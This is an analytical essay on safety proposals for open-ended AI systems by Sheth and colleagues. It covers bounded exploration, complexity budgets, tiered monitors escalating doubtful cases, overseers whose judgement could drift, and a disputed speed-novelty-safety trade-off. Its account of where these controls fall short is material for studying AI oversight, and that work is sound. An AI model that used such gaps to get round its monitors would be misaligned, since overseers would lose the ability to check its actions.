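A creator can limit what a growing system tries, as well as judge the results. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping an open-ended system's exploration within a distance ε of behaviour already known to be safe. A robot that has carried glasses safely at 1 metre a second might try 1.1, but not 3. If each successful speed counts as safe, the robot could still reach 3 metres a second in twenty steps. If the safe region never grows, though, the system will probably run out of new things to try. So the creator has to let the region expand to keep growth open-ended, and safety then depends on the test at each step.

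Distance is also hard to define outside simple cases. Changing one ingredient can make a recipe poisonous while leaving its text almost identical. Sheth and colleagues suggest using language models to assess novelty and risk where no formal measure exists, but the limit would then be only as reliable as those models.

Another of their proposals, a complexity budget, limits how much each product may differ from the one before, or how much more complex it may be, so that people can keep up. If complexity may rise by 2 percent with each product, it can still grow to more than seven times its original level after 100 increases. The budget gives reviewers time to learn but doesn't ensure they learn fast enough. It also wouldn't catch a simple but dangerous product.

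Sheth and colleagues also want oversight to develop along with the system. Monitors that need little compute would check everything and send doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. Some of the overseers might themselves be open-ended systems that learn to assess new kinds of products as they appear. This would keep the tests from going out of date, but it would give the creator a second growing system whose judgement could drift. Regularly testing the overseers on cases that people have judged would reveal some of that drift. Until oversight is good enough, the creator can confine the system to simulations or limit its actions in the real world.

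### Speed, novelty and safety

These limits make a system slower or less inventive. Sheth and colleagues claim more generally that nobody can maximise the speed, novelty and safety of an open-ended system at once, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural, but support it with a diagram and an example and don't derive it from their definition of open-endedness.

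The example is OpenClaw, a program that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its registry of add-ons grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Fast growth and poor security occurred together, but we can't tell how much one caused the other without comparing the registry to one that grew more slowly or checked its add-ons better. Also, the number of users measures popularity, not the speed or novelty of what a system produces.

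Improving any two of speed, originality and safety does not always worsen the third. A program that invents melodies could become faster and more original without harming anyone. Fixing a bug in a safety filter could make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive. A trade-off appears only when no such easy improvements remain.

A weaker claim is much easier to defend. Suppose people have to review every product before its release, and have 40 hours a day between them. If a familiar product takes one hour to review, they can approve 40 a day. If a more novel one takes four hours, they can approve only ten, and to release more they would have to check less carefully. In general,

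products per day × review hours per product ≤ review hours available per day.

This limit depends on how much people can check, so it can change. A tool that halved the time of each review would let them approve twice as many products just as safely, as long as the reviews stayed as reliable. A creator could then allow more speed or novelty, but only as fast as checking improved.

Sheth and colleagues recommend choosing the balance openly when designing a system, because research teams may otherwise favour speed and novelty without deciding to. That is good advice even if the general claim is unproved. A system that makes art or games can explore freely with weaker safeguards, while one that designs drugs should explore more slowly, because its mistakes could be severe or impossible to reverse.
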